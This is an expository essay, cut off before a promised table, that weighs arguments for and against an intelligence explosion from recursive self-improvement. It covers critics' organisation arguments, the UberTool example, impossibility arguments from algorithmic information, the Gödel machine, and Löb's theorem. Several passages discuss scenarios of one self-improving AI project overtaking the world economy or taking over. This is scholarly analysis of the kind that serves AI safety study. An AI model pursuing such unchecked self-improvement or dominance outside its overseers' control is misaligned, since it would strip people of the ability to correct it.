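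In *Singularity, part 5*, a later Foresight Institute essay, Hall separated two things that people call intelligence. One is IQ, which hardly changes during a scientist's life, and the other is the knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community, which grow all the time. Today's scientists may have a slightly lower average IQ than those of Galileo's day, because there are so many more of them, yet together they can do far more. A better instrument or method spreads from its inventor to thousands of colleagues, much as a useful mutation spreads through a population. Hall therefore thought that the stock of knowledge is what improves itself, and he expected a self-improving AI to look like the scientific community but run faster.

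Hall's test case in the Foresight Institute essay was a robot whose brain contains 100,000 first-rate human-level minds, each running a hundred times faster than a person. It could do ten million years of individual research in one year. Hall was willing to call it "hyperhuman", but he denied that it could understand anything people could not have understood given enough centuries. He argued that a community of people could simulate any computer, so no program could be beyond them in principle.

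However, people can simulate a program without understanding it. A thousand clerks could work through a chess program by hand, one instruction each, and produce excellent moves that none of them could explain. So Hall's argument does not rule out a machine whose ideas we could not understand. It is also consistent with much of what defenders of seed AI claim. If AIs could fit a century of scientific progress into a year, most people would probably call that an intelligence explosion, even if the ideas were not of a new kind.

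### Better tools for everyone

Chiang reached a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* article. He saw no reason to think that people ten thousand years ago were less intelligent than people today. We can do more because we inherit tools from earlier generations, many of them for thinking. Arabic numerals make multiplication much easier than Roman numerals do, but they don't make anyone smarter, just as switching from pliers to a wrench makes a bolt easier to tighten but doesn't make anyone stronger.

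Chiang's organisation argument starts from the observation that people use existing tools to invent more powerful ones. An inventor gains something from a new tool, but everyone else gains much more, and some of them use it to invent the next one. Calculus let Newton solve new problems, for example, and later mathematicians used it to develop techniques that he never had. Because this improvement takes place across a civilisation, Chiang concludes that one mind working alone should not expect to reproduce it.

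Chiang illustrated the argument with a program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person for one year. He compared this to locking a programmer in a room for a hundred years with a single task, and he did not expect much to come of it. He also pointed to James Watson and Francis Crick, who published the structure of DNA in 1953. Both stayed active for decades, but other people invented the methods for reading DNA and for copying it cheaply. Chiang doubted that fast AI versions of the two men would have done as well as the world's molecular biologists.

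The programmer in the locked room is both alone and cut off from outside information, but an AI with internet access would not be cut off. The DNA example avoids this problem, since Watson and Crick could read everything their colleagues published. But they had only a few decades of ordinary working life, while thousands of other people were looking for the same discoveries. Their record shows that in a crowded field the next advance usually comes from someone else, but it is weaker evidence of what they could have done with a hundred times as many working hours.

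Chiang also made a form of the stalling claim when he asked why we should believe that a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that the gap looks impossible to cross only because Chiang made it so wide. If someone with an IQ of 300 could produce someone with an IQ of 301, fifty such steps would reach 350. But this assumes that each step is about as easy as the one before, which is the point in dispute.

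The blogger argued more convincingly that AI developers can improve a system without understanding it. They can give a neural network more computing power, and it often performs better even though nobody can explain what happens inside. This answers Chiang's doubt that intelligence has a simple "knob" to turn. It is a weaker answer to the organisation argument, because the computing power comes from chip designers, factories and power stations, and a lone program would have to get it from them.

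Chiang's later essays deal more with what current AI lacks than with whether it could improve itself. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he adopted Chollet's distinction between skill (how well someone does a task) and intelligence (how efficiently someone gains new skills). He judged that programs had made great progress in skill and very little in intelligence.

### Intelligence outside the brain

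Chollet went further than Chiang in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). For Chiang, shared tools add to what an intelligent person can do. For Chollet, they are part of the intelligence itself. His argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence is always intelligence in some situation. A brain works together with a body, an environment and a culture, and is good at the problems they present.
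2. Most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in the knowledge, tools and institutions of their civilisation.
3. No single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

He concluded that a better brain alone would not bring much greater ability, and that an AI with such a brain could not design something smarter than itself, just as no single person could.

To support the first premise, Chollet imagined a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. For the second, he wrote that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be only a hairless ape. He also claimed that a scientist with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact than one with an IQ of 130, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. If that is right, something other than the brain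 must be holding the cleverer scientist back. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a post on Florent Crivello's website, quotes Chollet's conclusion that our environment is currently the "bottleneck to our intelligence".

Chimpanzees that live among people show that a brain can depend on its surroundings and still make a great difference to what happens in them. The IQ comparison covers a narrow range, since all the scientists in it have human brains of similar size and speed. It gives little guidance about a machine that differs from Feynman as much as Feynman differed from a chimpanzee.

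Chollet's third premise has another problem. When he wrote, no civilisation had built a superhuman general intelligence either, yet he expected ours to do so one day. He evidently did not think a long record of failure proves that a civilisation can't succeed, so he needs some other reason to think it proves that an individual can't, and only the second premise can supply one.

The essay also makes a stalling claim, which Chollet applied to civilisation as well as to lone agents. He thought that systems which improve themselves meet bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from their surroundings, so their progress is usually linear or S-shaped, as the passage in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* puts it. He expected civilisation's self-improvement to continue at a "roughly linear pace" with AI as part of it. Hall, by contrast, saw exponential growth in science. They were looking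 at much the same history, so part of the disagreement must come from what each chose to measure. The number of published papers can double repeatedly while the number of major discoveries per decade hardly changes.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Tying the definition to a range of tasks preserves his claim that intelligence depends on the situation. In 2025 he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build general AI and use it to speed up science. This aim is compatible with his essay, which denied only that such an AI would then quickly become far smarter by itself.

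### Knowledge scattered across billions of people

Mahoney took part in the debate on mailing lists, including SL4, which Yudkowsky had started for discussion of advanced AI. In June 2008, he asked whether anyone had even a simple model of recursive self-improvement (*Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney 2008). He wanted a simulated world in which programs made themselves more intelligent without outside information or a test set by someone else. If nobody could build such a model, he asked, why believe that people were about to achieve recursive self-improvement in reality?

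He listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he noted that about ten million bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn a billion bits, so people should be able to understand their own design. Against, he wrote that an agent able to recognise a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, and that a program cannot create another of greater algorithmic complexity. Either argument against would support the impossibility claim, but only for a closed system.

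Mahoney made the restriction explicit in a message that September. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), a reply on the same list, reproduces it in full. Mahoney did not count education, evolution, cultural development or economic growth as recursive self-improvement, because each draws on outside information or serves a goal that differs from those of the people or organisms involved, as a teacher's goals differ from a student's. His doubts about recursive self-improvement therefore do not apply to how a society becomes more capable. The boundary is not entirely clear, since he was willing to count books about how to write books, which are surely part of culture.

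Mahoney's own plan for AI, which he first proposed in 2008 and described again in July 2011, relied on society. A user would type a message into something like an email program with no address box, and the message would go to anyone who might be interested, human or machine. The network would have many specialists, each competent in a narrow subject, and an index spread among them would direct each message to those most likely to help. No one would own the whole network. The owners of specialist programs would compete to build a reputation for useful answers, which would let them charge others for a higher place in the rankings.

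The programmers would do a small share of the work. They would write the rules by which the computers exchange messages, and everyone else would supply the knowledge and the hardware. Mahoney compared this to the World Wide Web, whose first protocol and page format took one person six weeks to design and program, while millions of people built the Web itself. Delivering messages would be fairly easy. If every computer passed each message to two others at random, a message could reach a billion computers in roughly thirty rounds. Judging which messages matter to whom would be much harder. A correspondent pointed out that people's interests depend on their goals, so a message similar to one's own is not always worth reading. Mahoney agreed that the problem was hard and left it for the market to solve.

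He did not expect one person or firm to do it all because he thought it would cost too much. In 2013 he estimated that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars), a figure that covers several billion human-level intelligences. Clark (2017), in *Import AI*, a newsletter about AI research, lists what Mahoney thought the complete system would need, including 10^26 operations per second and 10^25 bits of memory. Divided among ten billion people, that is 10^16 operations per second and 10^15 bits each.

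Most of the money would be spent on collecting what people know. According to *The Future of AI* (Mahoney, 2025), the system needs a billion bits from each person, collected as fast as that person can speak or type. At the 7 bits per second that Clark reports, this takes almost 40,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of eight-hour days. A total of $1 quadrillion is about $140,000 for each of the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013, or about $3.60 for each of those hours.

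We can reconstruct Mahoney's version of the organisation argument from these writings. An AI that replaces human labour needs most of what people know, which is spread over billions of people and slow to collect. So the AI will be the work of a large part of humanity, and its programmers will write only a small piece. The reasoning is sound for the task he chose, but a seed AI's task is narrower. To design its successor, it needs to know a lot about computers, mathematics and learning, but not how each of the world's bakers and nurses does the job. Language models have also learned much from text that people had already written for other purposes, and using that text costs far less than interviewing everyone.

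By the end of 2025, Mahoney still stood by the estimate and rejected Good's picture of a machine that passes human intelligence and then does the same again. He wrote that intelligence can't be placed on a line with one threshold, because computers have long beaten people on some tests and lost to them on others. He had moved from his distributed network to language models and data compression. In 2008 he had wanted the system to have many owners mainly so that no single failure could stop it, but now he worried that a few billionaires would control what everyone sees.

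Hanson also thought that what a mind knows matters more than how it works, but his reasons came from economics. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to make the decisive difference. Hanson replied that a powerful mind also needs a huge amount of content, by which he meant facts, skills and particular methods. He thought highly of Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written EURISKO, and his team had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson thought it was a fantasy to expect raw data and a clever architecture to be enough. He expected groups that shared components and built on one another's work to beat loners who started from nothing.

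The success of language models suggests that Hanson was right about where the content comes from but wrong about how a machine could acquire it. The models' developers feed huge amounts of text into a fairly simple architecture, which is much closer to what he called a fantasy than to Cyc. But the text is content in his sense, and countless people wrote it. A program with the same architecture and no access to human writing would know nothing about medicine or law.

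### The UberTool example

Hanson used an imaginary company, UberTool, to ask how one project could outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his debate with Yudkowsky; "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. Hanson began with ordinary tools. A better lathe helps a workshop make better drills, which help it make a better lathe. Such loops exist throughout the economy and contribute to growth. Now and then a group of tools improves especially fast because each is very useful for improving the others. Hanson thought these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history had lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

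UberTool believes it has found the tools for another such burst. It plans to spend millions improving them and to keep the main results to itself until it can move into other industries. A seed AI would be in a similar position, except that its tools would be the parts of its own mind.

Suppose, for illustration, that UberTool starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and grows by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It needs about 90 years to catch up. If it doubles every year instead, it needs about 21. But if the doubling stops after five years, UberTool is 32 times its original size and still has less than 30 millionths of the world's capacity. For the plan to work, the company must therefore grow much faster than everyone else for a long time.

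UberTool's tools must also be useful for almost everything. If they account for a tenth of the cost of making a car, UberTool can reduce that cost by only a tenth, even if the tools become free. The rest of the cost depends on thousands of other products that other firms are improving. Secrecy is also a disadvantage, because outsiders cannot improve a tool they have never seen. A company that sold its tools would lose its lead, but its customers would help improve them.

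Hanson's argument depends on the claims that progress comes from many small improvements to many different things, that no small set of tools accounts for most of it, and that a secretive group loses the benefit of other people's work. If all three are true, one project is very unlikely to overtake the rest of the economy. This is a version of the organisation argument in which the economy is the organisation, and its members need not know one another or share a goal.

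He found a real-world counterpart to UberTool in Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart planned for his team to build computer tools that would make it better at building computer tools. The team produced impressive early versions of hypertext and shared documents, but it did not race ahead of the industry. Companies took up its ideas over the following decades. One case cannot settle the matter, and Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, a difference Yudkowsky considered decisive.

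Human origins fit Hanson's argument less well. Our ancestors had an advantage that other species could not buy or copy, and they took over. According to Hall, the Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, but their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared from Europe within 6,000 years of modern humans arriving. Hall inferred that modern humans had some general ability to learn that the Neanderthals lacked. An AI with a comparable advantage might not need to trade with anyone. But modern humans lived in groups and shared what they learned, so this is not an example of a lone agent winning.

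When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the idea of a sudden takeover in 2014, Hanson answered with the post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, in which he again doubted that a small team could find an improvement large and widely useful enough to make one possible. He accepts that machines could speed up growth. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described a future economy of emulations, or software copies of human brains, that might double in size every month or so. These emulations specialise, trade and compete as people do.

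### How large the community must be

Chiang thought AIs could possibly take the place of the people in his argument, but asked how many it would take. The surest way would be to reproduce all of civilisation in software, with eight billion human-level AIs. To see whether fewer would do, he considered the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It employed few scientists, but had to recruit them from the combined populations of the United States and Europe. If only one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics, he reasoned, developers might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one physicist. He suspected that a community as inventive as humanity might have to be nearly as large.

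This treats AIs like children, whose talents no one can choose in advance. If developers had one AI physicist, they could run more copies of it and would not need the thousands of others. But Hall's reply to the argument from inductive bias suggests that many copies of one physicist might not do as well as many different physicists, if the copies all made the same assumptions.

Mahoney's figure of several billion intelligences and Chiang's of eight billion also apply to larger tasks than a seed AI's. Mahoney wanted to replace all human work, and Chiang wanted to match all human invention. A seed AI has to match only the people who design AI systems, along with whatever they depend on. Hall's community of research-level AIs comes closer to that, but his figure of 100,000 minds described an impressive robot, not the minimum needed. None of the five worked out how many different minds it takes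 to design a better AI, and the strength of the organisation argument depends heavily on that number. A single data centre might hold all the minds needed if there were fifty, but a lone project would have very little chance if it needed fifty million.

### Where the critics agree and differ

All five think that a mind's achievements depend mainly on knowledge and tools that other minds have produced. They also agree that a society can use its existing capabilities to develop greater ones, and four of them explicitly say this is already happening. Mahoney is the exception only because he uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for closed systems.

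| Critic | What a lone agent lacks | Claims supported | Could AIs form the community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | A variety of assumptions, and colleagues to correct its own | Organisation argument | Yes, once they reach the level of research scientists |
| Mahoney | Knowledge spread over billions of people | Impossibility claim for closed systems; organisation argument otherwise | Partly: his network includes both people and machines |
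| Chollet | The civilisation that holds most of our intelligence | Organisation argument, and a stalling claim that extends to civilisation | They would join ours, and progress would stay roughly linear |
| Chiang | Other people's tools and ideas | Organisation argument, with some support for the stalling claim | Possibly, but it might take billions |
| Hanson | Content and tools from the whole economy | Organisation argument | Yes, and their economy could grow very fast |

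They differ most over what would happen once machines made up the community. Hall and Hanson expect such a community to advance much faster than ours, so they object only to the idea that a lone program could produce an intelligence explosion. A seed AI that could turn itself into a large and varied group would meet their objection. It would not satisfy Chollet, who thinks that bottlenecks slow down civilisations too. Chiang accepts that AIs might replace the people in the community, but doubts that anyone could afford enough of them.

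## Whether a program can exceed its maker at all

Of the five critics, only Mahoney supported the impossibility claim, and only for closed systems. The general claim that a program cannot exceed its maker is older than the idea of a seed AI. In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" If a machine does only what its designer built it to do, it is hard to see where any extra skill would come from.

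Ashby thought a program could exceed its maker. Listing the possible moves in a game is easy, but selecting a good one is hard. A weak player can write a program that tries many styles of play against one another and keeps whichever wins most often. The programmer has to know the rules and be able to tell who won, but doesn't have to know why that style won. Ashby later described machines that do the selecting as amplifiers of intelligence.

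His point also bears on Mahoney's argument that an agent able to recognise a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. People recognise a stronger chess player by losing to one. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a moment, while finding those two factors takes much longer. But research often has no outcome as clear as a win at chess.

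### Samuel, Wiener and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon supplied a working example. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in piece count. Samuel chose the features, and the program learned their weights, including whether each feature was good or bad for the player. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

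Samuel's checkers program did not play at master level. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a monumental achievement that never lived up to its billing, and in 1965 the world champion beat it in all four games they played by mail. But the program had become much better at checkers than Samuel himself, which is the comparison that matters for the claim that a program cannot exceed its maker.

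Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The checkers program worked from a fixed list of features, yet people who had played against it found its tactics original. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only years later.

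Wiener also ranked machines by level. A machine at the lowest level follows a fixed policy, and one at the next level improves its policy from experience, as the checkers program did. He saw no definite limit to the number of levels a machine could have, though he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. Samuel built his program to operate at the second level, but a seed AI would have to reach higher levels on its own.

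Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

Samuel was right that his checkers program's skill followed from his instructions and the games it played, and Wiener was also right that Samuel did not have that skill himself, since the program could beat him. Similarly, someone who writes a program to find the millionth prime number has, in a sense, put the answer in without knowing what it is. The impossibility argument needs a stronger claim than Samuel's, that a program can have no ability its programmer lacked, and the checkers program is a counterexample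 to that claim.

Samuel disagreed with Wiener mainly about whether machines have a will and how dangerous they are. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. But he also criticised Wiener for having underrated computers in 1952 and mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

### Von Neumann's threshold

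Most manufacturing produces things simpler than the machines that make them, as when a machine tool cuts bolts. Living things, however, produce offspring as complex as themselves, and some lineages have become more complex over many generations. The mathematician John von Neumann explained this difference in work published in 1966, after his death, which Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex and capable than itself.

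Von Neumann proved the narrower claim that a machine can build one more complex than itself. He designed a machine in an imaginary grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. One part of the machine, the constructor, reads a description from a tape and builds whatever it describes. A second part copies the tape, and a third runs the other two in turn. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a duplicate, copies the tape and attaches the copy, so that the duplicate can do the same. If the tape describes the machine plus an extra device, the machine builds this more complex version.

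The rest of von Neumann's argument was conjecture. He did not calculate where the threshold lies or prove that growth above it would be explosive, and his notion of complexity was only intuitive. His machine also does not invent the extra device, because someone has to write the description on the tape or a lucky copying error has to produce it. The proof therefore shows that a machine can build something more complex than itself when given a plan, but a seed AI would also have to create the plan.

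### The argument from algorithmic information

A later version of the impossibility claim is mathematical and concerns where the information in such a plan could come from. The algorithmic information in an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a million zeros contains very little, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses contains about a million bits, because there is almost never a shorter way to describe it than listing every toss.

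Suppose that a program P₁ writes a program P₂, which writes P₃, and so on. The system is closed, and it is deterministic, so the same start always leads to the same result. To specify the nth program, we don't need to write it out. We can give P₁ and the number n, with a fixed instruction to run each program in turn and stop at the nth. Writing K for algorithmic information, this gives

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c

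where log₂ n is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write n, and c is a constant for the fixed instruction. (Marking where the number ends takes a few more bits.) For a million rewrites, log₂ n is 19.9, so the whole series adds about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. A billion rewrites would add about 30.

Mahoney proved a limit of this kind for self-improving programs. Yampolskiy concludes from it that such programs, even if possible in theory, could gain very little knowledge in practice. If greater intelligence requires more algorithmic information, a closed seed AI could become only slightly more intelligent.

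### Mahoney's model

Mahoney's proof uses a formal model of self-improvement in which a goal is a rule that scores every possible output. A program has the goal if extra running time can raise its score and never lowers it. Roughly, a second program improves on the first if it has the same goal and scores higher in the same time. Each program must also print its successor when given the input −1. The first program is recursively self-improving if this produces an endless series in which every program improves on the one before.

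As in the message that Denis reproduces, no outside information may enter the series. The programs must have the goal from the start and be able to compute it and test their progress towards it.

A very simple program can meet these conditions. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible. The first program prints the number of steps it has been allowed, the second prints twice that number, the third three times that number, and each writes its successor by raising the multiplier by one. Each program prints a larger number than the last, and the series never ends. The nth program differs from the first only in its multiplier, so the information grows as slowly as the formula requires.

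The model therefore does not show that a closed system cannot improve itself. Mahoney wrote a self-improving program to accompany the paper and called it "rather trivial". But the definition includes programs nobody would call intelligent.

Denis, another member of the mailing list, objected that self-rewriting was an illusion. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, keeps a changing list of the moves it still has to make. An observer could call that list a program that rewrites itself, although the program that manages it stays the same. Mahoney agreed that nobody can draw a firm line between code and data. He conceded that, by his definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program that does better when it has more time. If so, the important question is how much a program can gain by running for longer, which the formula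 does not cover.

### Great ability from a short program

Yudkowsky made running time central to his reply, the 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepted the mathematics but denied that more algorithmic information means more ability. Random noise has the most information for its length, and a program that took in many random bits would gain information without becoming any cleverer.

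A small amount of information can also produce something very capable. Yudkowsky imagined a program that simulates an evolving world, runs a competition among 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely intricate, but it contains hardly more algorithmic information than the rules of the competition, because those rules are enough to produce it. He guessed that the laws of physics might fit into 500 bits. If so, a 500-bit program could in principle generate the history of the universe, including every scientist in it.

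AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. Suppose we stop one copy after a single game and another after 40 million. The first plays almost at random, while the second can beat any person. If the training is deterministic, the only difference between their shortest descriptions is the number of games, and 40 million takes about 25 bits to write. The trained network fills a large file, but anyone with the original program and enough time could produce that file again, so the second copy's extra ability came from computation.

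AlphaZero played chess better than everyone who had worked on it, just as Samuel's program had played checkers better than he did. But its learning procedure stayed fixed and its gains shrank as training went on, so it isn't evidence against the stalling claim.

Yampolskiy sets out a version of the impossibility claim that does not involve information. Suppose that a program cannot solve a certain problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The argument depends on equating what a program can do now with what it could do after any amount of further work. By this reasoning, a child who will one day become a surgeon can already operate. Yudkowsky jokingly makes a similar objection, that Einstein's mother must have been an exceptional physicist if nothing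 can be smarter than its maker.

A more technical argument starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for all programs, and one that does it correctly for every program up to a certain size must itself be at least about that large. Some critics infer that a mind must take in more information to become better at mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that the result sets only an upper limit on what a program of a given size can do, and that raising this limit does not in itself make a program more capable. He added that he would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem even for all machines with 50.

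He also asked what mathematics a mind could learn by observing the world that it could not learn by thinking alone. Given unlimited memory, a program with no outside input could simulate a universe full of mathematicians and read their books. He conceded that even this program would have limits and could not, for example, solve the hundredth case of the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops.

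Yudkowsky's examples depend on running time that no real computer could provide. They refute the claim that a closed system cannot become more capable, but they don't show how much a closed program in a data centre could gain. AlphaZero is better evidence on this point, though only for games where the program has the complete rules.

Most problems require information from outside the program. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, a closed program can't work out how it landed, and neither can any successor it writes. Reasoning alone will not reveal the side effects of a new drug either. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind has to look at the stars to find out where in the universe it is. Designing an AI may require outside information only in part. A program can test many algorithms by running them, but it has to measure how a new chip behaves.

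### The Gödel machine

None of this explains how a program could tell which changes to make. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, designed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it works:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be a poor one, and with a second program that searches for proofs.
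2. It also has a set of axioms, statements that it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, what is known about its surroundings, and its goal, which is usually to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of its life.
3. The search program produces possible rewrites, together with attempted proofs about them.
4. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
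5. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. It may replace any of its software, including the program that searches for proofs.

The machine is a single agent, but it can take in observations and use them in its proofs, so it is not a closed system. It also does not have to calculate the exact value of a change. For example, to justify doubling the speed of part of its proof search, it may only have to show that the rewrite will save more time over the machine's remaining life than it takes to make.

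Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The machine compares a rewrite with everything its search might find later, so it does not accept a design just because it beats every small variation. Suppose a rewrite would bring 110 units of expected reward, while waiting would bring 120 because a better rewrite is likely to turn up soon. The machine then can't prove that it should switch, so it keeps searching. The proof is short because the option of leaving the code alone already includes all later rewrites.

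But the theorem shows that a rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what the machine's own search would otherwise find, not with the best possible program. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, and even consistent axioms may describe the world wrongly. It also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite.

The search could take an extremely long time. It tries every possible method of writing proofs and gives shorter methods more time. Schmidhuber proved that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best method would, however hard the proof is. For a method 100 binary digits long, that factor can be about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, 10³⁰ steps would take more than two thousand times the age of the universe. The machine may speed up its own search, but only after it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile.

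Some improvements cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. His reassurance that people cannot do much without a proof either is hard to accept, because engineers constantly adopt changes that did well in tests. The machine could use test results too, since its axioms cover probability, but it would still have to prove formally that they justify the change.

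### Trusting a successor

A program that relies on proof faces another difficulty when it replaces the part of itself that does the proving. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is good, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, since the successor is useful partly because it will think of things the original has not. The original therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

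Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a program can prove about its successor. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot give a general guarantee of its own reasoning, or of a successor that reasons in the same way.

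The original program could give its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the successor would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so a program meant to rewrite itself a thousand times would have to start with a thousand layers of axioms to give up. A rewrite that makes a calculation faster and leaves every answer the same causes less trouble, because the program can compare the two versions without judging all the reasoning that depends on them.

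Yampolskiy mentions a related problem, the procrastination paradox. If a change would be equally valuable today or tomorrow, a program may always have a reason to postpone it, and so never make it. Schmidhuber's paper includes a variant of the Gödel machine that would break such a simple tie, because it makes a change as soon as it can prove that doing so is no worse than waiting.

Löb's theorem stops a program from proving, by its own standards, that a new program's reasoning can always be trusted, but it does not stop the program from building a better one. People are in the same position. Mathematicians rely on the usual axioms of arithmetic partly because nobody has found a contradiction in them, and Yudkowsky expected the designers of a self-improving AI to give it those axioms for the same reason. A program can also test a successor and keep the old version in case something goes wrong,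 as a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, does. But tests can miss serious faults, and even a small chance of a mistake in each rewrite adds up over thousands of rewrites.

### What survives of the impossibility claim

The claim that nothing can build something smarter than itself is false for particular skills, as checkers and chess programs show, and none of these arguments establishes it for intelligence in general. They do support two narrower claims. A closed program cannot discover facts that its starting information doesn't settle, and a program that requires proof of every change will miss many good changes and can't fully verify its successors. A seed AI that runs experiments and accepts good evidence avoids the first limit and much of the second, but it will sometimes be wrong.

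Both limits also apply to groups. A thousand deterministic AI scientists sealed in a data centre, with no instruments or outside news, would form one closed system, and their millionth design would still add only about 20 bits to what they started with. They could not prove their shared reasoning sound either. The mathematics therefore does not support the organisation argument, because the same limits apply to a community and a lone program. Any advantage a community has must come from practical matters, such as how many different approaches it can try and how quickly.

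## Whether one agent can become an organisation by copying itself

The main reply to the organisation argument is that if it takes a community to build a much smarter system, an AI might become that community by running many copies of its own program. Defenders of seed AI argue that if science advances because many people work on it, it should also advance when many AIs work on it. They expect turning one capable AI into a large group to be quick compared with building the first.

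Critics can accept that copying is easy and still doubt that ten thousand copies of one engineer would amount to a research community, because the members of a real community have learned different things and disagree about what to try next.

### One mind or many

The reply describes what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a collective superintelligence, a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any mind or organisation that exists now. *AGIs as collectives*, an online essay that borrows the term, predicts that developers would copy even a single general AI many times to get more work done, and let the copies share what they learned.

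According to the essay, a person with a brain twice the usual size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a brain fit together closely, whereas two people can connect only through language. But a group is easier to redesign. A firm can change who reports to whom in an afternoon, and nobody can do anything similar to a brain. A group of AIs could keep improving its own division of labour, which would be a kind of self-improvement even if no member became any smarter.

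One reader of the essay doubted that the line between one AI and several is always clear, and suggested testing it by cutting the cables between two sets of computers and seeing whether both halves still pursue goals competently. If every machine runs a complete copy, both halves will. Copies that have learned different things also no longer have all the same knowledge. A seed AI that copied itself in this way would therefore start as a single agent and become an organisation. Defenders of seed AI can accept that, provided the program needs no outside help to make the change.

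### Organisations that already improve themselves

Becoming an organisation may not be enough. In the LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Sebastian Benthall argued that many organisations are already more intelligent than any person. He counted a firm's computers as part of the firm. These organisations have goals, are far better than an individual at the skills those goals require, and pay for analysts, software and AI research to improve further.

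Muehlhauser had objected in conversation that no organisation beats people at everything they do, and gave composing music as an example. He also said that the brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answered that a firm doesn't need musical skill if its aims don't involve music, and that organisations can use warehouses of computers too.

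If Benthall is right, organisations have been improving themselves for a long time without an intelligence explosion. To cause one, a group of copies would need some advantage over an ordinary firm, such as greater speed or an easier way to pass on skills.

Readers of his post also disagreed about whether large systems must become inefficient. One gave the internet's address system as a working example of a database that can spread over more and more machines while the total work grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. Another replied that few problems divide so easily. One research result can change what everyone else should be doing, whereas address lookups don't affect each other's answers.

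### How long 10,000 copies would take

The parallel exponent, λ, measures how well research can be divided among workers. N workers do N^λ times as much research as one worker, so doubling the number of workers doubles the output if λ is 1 and adds nothing if λ is 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that designing a successor takes 1,000 researcher-years. One AI that works ten times as fast as a person would need 100 years. The table shows how long the job would take 10,000 copies of that AI, and how long it would take 1,000 people.

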